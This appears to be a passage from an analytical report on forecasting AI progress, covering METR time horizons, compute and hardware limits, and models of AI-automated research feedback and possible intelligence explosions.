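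METR's own data contain the same S-curves. In METR's equation, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the success rate on one-hour tasks takes about 2.6 years to climb from 10% to 90%. After that, a benchmark of only one-hour tasks would be nearly useless for measuring further progress, even if the horizon kept growing just as fast.

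When scores get that close to the maximum, researchers say the benchmark has saturated. Kwa and colleagues noted that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, which was one reason for creating the time horizon. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one does not extend the old trend, because the scores are not comparable. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) adds that progress on one benchmark may reveal little about another. For example, a forecaster could not have predicted from speech recognition scores up to 2013 that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

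METR's time horizon has no maximum, so the chart may not show a plateau when a model solves most of the longest tasks. Saturation of the task set appears instead as a wide confidence interval, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

The sceptic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's tasks are saturated only at a 50% success rate, leaving plenty of room at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, and METR can measure an 80% horizon with shorter tasks, of which it has more. But the objection doesn't favour an S-curve, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

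METR revised its tasks in January 2026 to delay saturation. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The revision narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models and made progress look faster.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
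| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The two columns do not cover exactly the same models, but the change also appears when the same two models are compared. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original tasks, a doubling time of 188 days, and 61-fold on the revised ones, a doubling time of 148 days.

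Kwa and colleagues had expected a change of tasks to move every model's horizon by the same factor, but the revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new set is better overall. The estimates for long tasks remain weak. Under timed conditions, people have completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, they will bend the most recent part of the trend, where a forecaster would look for an inflection point.

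The choice of tasks can also hide a trend completely. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported. Scores that are all zero fit the early part of an S-curve, the early part of an exponential, or no growth.

Even with a better set of tasks, the shape of the curve would depend on the units used to measure capability. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. The same progress is therefore roughly a straight line in units of ability and an exponential in hours. Hours are easier to understand, but they are not a natural unit of capability, and Lewis argues that capability has no natural unit.

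The conversion into hours could also change as tasks get longer. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with length in the same way beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a model that improves at a steady rate will progress quickly from one to the other, and the time horizon will seem to accelerate. The horizon will seem to level off at the same rate of improvement if week-long tasks are much harder.

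## Compute and hardware: combined trends and physical limits

The main inputs to capability have natural units, though capability itself may not. Forecasters can count arithmetic operations, chips, gigawatts and dollars, forecast each separately and combine the results. This takes more work than extending a single trend line, but it lets them ask which part of the trend would have to change before the whole trend slowed.

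### Multiplying the parts

Forecasters often build up effective compute in this way. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the operations, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought another chip. Training compute is itself the money spent on training multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so

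$$E = S \times P \times A$$

where $S$ is spending, $P$ is hardware price-performance and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose spending grows 2.5 times a year and then slows to 1.3 times, while the other two factors carry on as before.

| | Growth a year | Base-10 logarithm | Growth after spending slows | Base-10 logarithm |
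|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Price-performance | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 10.5 | 1.02 | 5.5 | 0.74 |

Spending growth drops from 150% a year to 30%, but the doubling time of effective compute only lengthens from 3.5 months to 4.9.

### The latest estimates

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and AI chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI gets by counting training operations directly. The estimates cover different periods, so the match is partly luck.

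Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from what models can do and often don't know how much compute went into them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) calls it software progress, because it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. It gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement each year.

| | Growth a year | Range |
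|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.36 to 1.66 (90%) |
| Training compute | 5 | 4 to 6 (90%) |
| Software efficiency | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Effective compute (the last two multiplied) | 50 | 10 to 250 (80%) |

We calculated the last range by assuming that errors in training compute and software efficiency are independent, so their variances add on a logarithmic scale. The variance for software is about a hundred times larger, so a better estimate of training compute would hardly narrow the forecast.

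Some of the methods behind the software estimates are fragile. One tracks how much compute models need to reach a chosen level of ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI dismisses such results as outliers, but the central estimates it collected for training language models still range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

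Narrower definitions give lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress of about 1.6 times a year for a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which covers running models rather than training them, finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A forecaster who multiplies training compute by either figure is estimating a different quantity.

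The factors may also depend on one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as much at $3\times10^{16}$. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would therefore rise as developers bought more compute, even if they invented nothing new. The researchers attribute 88% of their total efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

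If 88% of the logarithmic growth in $A$ comes from growth in training compute, slower spending in the example above also cuts the growth of $A$ from a factor of 3 a year to 1.8. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.3 a year instead of 5.5. The 88% is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated to $10^{23}$ operations from experiments that used at most $10^{18}$.

### Three eras of training compute

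Training compute has the longest record of the factors. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems and divided their history into three periods. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law. In the Deep Learning Era, it doubled about every six months. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015, when companies started training some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend at the time. Compute for these large models then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

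Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and found that compute for notable models was still growing about fourfold a year, which matches the earlier six-month doubling. The third era is less certain. Epoch AI now defines the frontier as the ten largest models at any time, and by that measure growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. The later rate is 3.3 times a year if the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with exceptionally large training runs. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early developers were using much less hardware than they could have, and that growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters.

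Epoch AI also checked the trend against later models. GPT-3 used $3\times10^{23}$ operations in May 2020. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives 1 to $3\times10^{25}$ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used $2\times10^{25}$. The test is not fully out-of-sample, because the data behind the growth rate included GPT-4. Using only data up to June 2020, a forecaster would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the frontier. Those rates give $0.8\times10^{25}$ and $7\times10^{25}$, a range that contains Epoch AI's estimate but spans almost a factor of nine.

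Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives the same figure for July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared.

### Processor slowdowns and the limits of chips

Hardware progress has slowed before. For about thirty years, chipmakers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's length, width and voltage to 70% of their previous values, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its previous value and voltage squared to 0.49 times, while frequency rises to 1.4 times. Each transistor therefore uses about half the power, so a chip with twice as many gets no hotter.

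Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak some current even when off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which they turn on. If the voltage stays fixed, the same reduction in transistor size doubles the heat per unit of area. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

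John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*, give successive growth rates for the speed of general-purpose processors.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015 to 2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

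They attribute the slowdown after 2003 to the end of Dennard scaling, the next slowdown partly to programs that cannot be split among many processors, and the last to the end of Moore's law. Extending the 52% trend from 2003 would have given a forecast of a 530-fold improvement by 2018, but the actual improvement was about ninefold.

AI chips avoided much of this slowdown because training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that thousands of small processors can do at the same time. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The rate is the same over a longer period, as Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016. But the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly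 figures makes it possible to separate these gains from changes in spending.

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Computing power sold | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

Growth in spending fell sharply in 2025, but the new chips made up for most of the slowdown. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have missed this, and could not count on a similar jump in chip performance the year after. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so performance in actual use may have grown at a different rate.

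In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when limits on transistor size would end progress in GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained nearly all the improvement. Assuming that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, they projected that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second.

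Their limit applies to 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, and an H100 already performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Designers can also make larger chips, stack them or connect more of them. The size of an atom limits how small a silicon transistor can be, but it doesn't cap the computing power of a data centre.

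Energy limits are harder to avoid. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy that a chip made with CMOS, the current transistor technology, must lose through switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate of the limit is $4.7\times10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. GPU efficiency has improved by about 28% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

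Even this limit applies to only one family of designs. Landauer's principle is more general. Any machine that erases a bit of information at room temperature must release at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat, whatever it is made of. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go lower, but nobody has built a practical one.

### The scarcest input

In the formula for effective compute, fast growth in one factor can make up for slow growth in another. Physical inputs are different, because chips without electricity cannot train anything. Forecasters therefore estimate the largest training run that each input would allow and take the smallest:

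$$C_{\max} = \min(C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{chips}},\ C_{\text{data}},\ C_{\text{capital}})$$

Suppose the chip supply allows a run of size 1 and triples every year, while the power supply allows a run of size 20 but grows only 50% a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run that chips allow | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
| Largest run that power allows | 20 | 30 | 45 | 68 | 101 | 152 | 228 |
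| Largest possible run | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 152 | 228 |

The largest run triples each year for four years, with no sign in the data of a slowdown. Growth then falls to 1.9 times in year 5 and 1.5 times in year 6. The new trend is a slower exponential, so an S-curve would also be the wrong forecast. To predict the slowdown, a forecaster needs data on power from the years when it was still plentiful.

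Actual bends are usually more gradual, because prices rise before an input runs out and developers who are short of power can buy more efficient chips or spread training over several sites.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI used this approach to ask whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
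|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Delays within the system | | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

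An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, and a token is a short piece of text or its equivalent in images or sound. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030, in line with the fourfold trend. It expected power to be the first limit, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be four times as efficient, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Developers can switch to 8-bit numbers only once, and Epoch AI doubts that runs will last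 more than a year. If compute kept growing fourfold a year after 2030 and only chip efficiency improved, power would have to grow about threefold a year.

Communication delay is one of the few physical limits in the table. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and data centres on the loop need two trips to synchronise each update to the model, so they can make at most 240 million updates in 300 days. With the largest batches of data that GPT-4 is thought to have used, that many updates would still allow a training run of $6\times10^{31}$ operations, 300 times more than the forecast.

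The data limit depends more on how developers design their models. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that text will run out sooner than Epoch AI's calculation suggests. The common Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. The essay estimates that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may need 240 tokens per active parameter. On that estimate, a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations would need about 2,800 trillion tokens, compared with 800 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains 500 trillion tokens of text, so developers would have to repeat data, add images and video, or generate text with AI models.

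When several limits are uncertain, the lowest of them tends to be lower than separate estimates of each may suggest. If four inputs each have an independent 80% chance of being sufficient, there is only a 41% chance that all four will be.

Epoch AI left open whether companies would be willing to pay, and returned to the question a year later in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once, so they will probably scale up in steps and wait for the results of each. Larger steps take longer. A company can rent chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a data centre costing billions takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute was then growing 2.2-fold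 a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the projected date to about 2035.

Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that the added delay could be half its estimate, and benchmarks that predicted profits better would let investors commit sooner.

### What 2025 and 2026 data show

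Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, and the actual record, held by Colossus 2, was 1.5 million.

Plans for the next two years fall short of the trend. The largest site Epoch AI lists for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 5 million on the trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.7 million in 14 months means doubling about every 11 months. Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, most sites that will open by then should already be under construction, although companies may expand them or have plans that Epoch AI has not found. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If the record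 kept doubling every 11 months, a single site would reach that size in the spring of 2030, and a developer could reach it earlier by linking several sites.

The scarcest part of the chip supply chain has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became more important, with its share of estimated component costs rising from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. AI companies could still get eight times as many processors by outbidding makers of phones and computers. Packaging and memory have almost no other buyers to outbid, so their supply to AI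 companies can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

The same arithmetic applies to computing power as a whole. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold. As Epoch AI points out, training can outpace total supply only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their share can still grow. But if their use grew as fast as training compute, their share would double every year, and a share of 25% would reach 100% in two years.

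Chip sales may have been slowing further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant, and the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Prices also suggest scarcity. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Todd notes that this could be a blip caused by demand for coding assistants. A forecaster cannot tell from a price rise alone whether supply has faltered or demand has surged.

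Capital is getting tighter, though AI developers have not cut back. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI expected lead times to slow. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations earned in cash by the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth would depend more on what investors believe. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes it as feasible for the main trends to continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

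### How slower compute would delay the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would mean for METR's measure. In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times algorithmic efficiency $A$. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute $E$:

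$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The proportional growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. It can stay constant only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

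where $g$ stands for a logarithmic growth rate and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\varepsilon$ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\varepsilon$ is constant. Models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each family. This rose to 95% when they replaced each model's training compute with the amount needed to get the same result at the most efficient balance of model size and data. They estimated $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes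 the horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and they do not consider two families decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays the projected arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require happen after the slowdown. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and every remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay. A milestone four doublings away is 28 months late, and one ten doublings away almost six years. The delays also grow if extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

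Progress since then has been faster than their starting trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year. This is inconsistent with a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. The essay attributes the faster progress to the temporary boost from reinforcement learning.

Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings more. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the rate METR found with its revised tasks, it will reach a month around the middle of 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay only later milestones.

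Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Human researchers make little difference to the result. When they added OpenAI's growing staff to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that did the research themselves could make a much larger difference, because their number and ability could increase even if compute grew slowly, but the model excludes this possibility by assumption.

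## Feedback from AI progress to AI research

If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, each improvement in AI can bring the next one sooner, even when compute grows slowly. Forecasters model this feedback with equations in which the growth rate depends on the level already reached.

### A trend that raises its own growth rate

The simplest such equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1+f}$$

where $A$ is the level of the technology, $c$ sets the pace and $f$ is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a proportional growth rate of $cA^f$. If $f$ is zero, this rate is constant and the solution is the exponential $A=A_0e^{ct}$. If $f$ is positive, growth speeds up as $A$ rises. If $f$ is negative, $A$ keeps rising but its proportional growth slows.

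When $f$ is not zero, we can collect the terms in $A$ and integrate:

$$A_0^{-f}-A^{-f}=f\,c\,t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=A_0\,(1-f g_0 t)^{-1/f}$$

Here $g_0=cA_0^f$ is the initial growth rate. For positive $f$, the bracket falls to zero at time $t^*=1/(fg_0)$, when $A$ becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, and growth towards it is hyperbolic. The three curves below start with the same growth rate, which would double $A$ every year if it stayed constant.

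| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=-0.2$ | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 21 | 30 |
| $f=0$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| $f=0.2$ | 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 57 | 7,400 | 44 million |

The last curve reaches infinity after 7.2 years, but for the first year or two it would be hard to tell from the others in noisy data.

On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes $2^{-f}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, which corresponds to an $f$ of 0.15. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

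$$4+4(0.9)+4(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{4}{1-0.9}=40\text{ months.}$$

The first ten doublings take 26 months and the first twenty take 35, but the fiftieth alone takes 17 hours. No developer could train and deploy a better model that often, so something the formula leaves out must slow growth before the 40 months are up.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies one such omission, the generation time, which is the time it takes to build a better system and start using it to develop the next. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into 40 months, so $A$ stays finite however large each improvement is. A hyperbola could still describe progress well until the generation time reaches that minimum, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

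Ord also shows that superexponential growth need not have a singularity. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough evidence to infer one. In the equation $dA/dt=A\ln A$, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of $A$, so the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 2, a much steeper drop than 10%. But the later doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, passing 40 months after about 12,000 doublings.

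### Returns to research effort

To estimate $f$ for AI, forecasters usually start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, $L$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so $\lambda$ is usually below 1. A positive $\beta$ means ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises.

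Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting this into the equation gives $dA/dt\propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, so

$$f=\lambda-\beta.$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Forecasters call $r$ the returns to research effort.

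As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency grows $r$ times as fast as research effort in the long run, so forecasters can estimate $r$ from past growth rates. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda=0.75$ and $\beta=2.4$, which gives an $r$ of 0.31. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, which implies technological growth of about 1.3% a year. With $r$ this low, feedback would fade out.

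Estimates of $r$ for AI software are much higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

These estimates depend on measures of efficiency and effort, and both are poor. If larger training runs produced some of the gains credited to researchers, as the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs suggests, the estimates of $r$ are too high. But Epoch AI thinks some earlier analyses relied on overly conservative estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the existing data and models are too flawed to settle the question.

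A high $r$ is also not enough if research needs more than labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds the condition that AI labour must be able to replace the compute used for experiments. Suppose research effort is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, $2/(1/L+1/C)$. If both start at 1, ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Chan and colleagues report mixed evidence. The limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they do.

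Tasks that only humans can do are another possible bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity grows at the slower of two rates, and the feedback becomes

$$f=\lambda\,\min(\eta,h)-\beta$$

where $\eta$ measures how fast effective compute rises with $A$, and $h$ measures how fast automation relieves the human bottleneck. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, $\beta$ is 0.5 and both rates are 1, $f$ is 0.25 and growth accelerates. If $h$ is only 0.4, $f$ is −0.2 and growth slows, although $\lambda/\beta$ is still 1.5. Making existing AI systems cheaper to run is then not enough, because they also have to learn the tasks that humans still do.

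### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines these effects in a simulation. Its main inputs are forecasts of compute and human staff, METR's time horizons, and estimates of how AI affects research. The simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. Use effective compute to estimate which coding tasks AI can do, then combine the work of human and AI coders. Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns.
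3. Combine coding labour with experiment compute to get the rate of experiments. Because each is of limited use without the other, faster coding helps less and less.
4. Multiply the rate of experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.
5. Use the resulting research effort to raise software efficiency, with a penalty because ideas get harder to find.

The new efficiency then feeds into the first step. The outputs are dates for milestones such as superintelligence and the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff.

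After coding is automated, the outcome depends mostly on research taste. In the median case, a doubling of efficiency improves taste by about 0.25 doublings but makes further progress about 0.32 doublings harder. The ratio, 0.79, corresponds to $r$. Since it is below 1, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But the inputs are uncertain, and in 38% of simulations successive doublings got shorter, producing a singularity. By the time of *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), that probability had risen to 51%, and the paper's measurements of taste would raise it to 88% if the recent trend continued. Even without such a singularity, the simulation can reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing.

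### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters instead of 33. It does not use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill. In the notation used here, its equations are

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-a}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}A^{1-\beta},\qquad a=\sigma\big(v\,(\ln CA-\ln E_{1/2})\big)$$

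where $L$ is now the human workforce, $C$ is compute and $a$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI automates half the tasks when effective compute, $CA$, reaches $E_{1/2}$, and $v$ determines how quickly the rest follow.

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI has automated half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. But output depends mostly on compute, so with the exponent on labour, $\alpha$, at about 0.21, near the middle of its range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes software progress only 2.6 times as fast.

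In this model, $f=\alpha v-\beta$ near full automation, because $1-a$ shrinks in proportion to $A^{-v}$ and the labour term therefore grows as $A^{\alpha v}$. In the parameter ranges, $\alpha v$ is at most 0.23 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3, so $f$ is always negative. The model's assumptions therefore exclude a software singularity, and long-run growth depends on adding compute and staff.

Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Compute grows 2.6-fold and the human workforce doubles each year until 2029, after which compute grows more slowly. The date of 99% automation is most sensitive to $\beta$ and $v$.

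Kwa's conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it, is too strong. The parameters are educated guesses, partly taken from other timelines models, so agreement between the models is weak evidence. The models also can't be tested on much earlier data, because AI automated hardly any research before 2025. The AI Futures Model, with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a 10% chance of dates after 2062.

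### The AI 2027 curve

The AI Futures Project had used a simpler forecast for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One version extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. It gave a 45% weight to a superexponential curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. On that curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even if AI does not speed up AI research.

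In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the physicist titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and only one more month to reach infinity.

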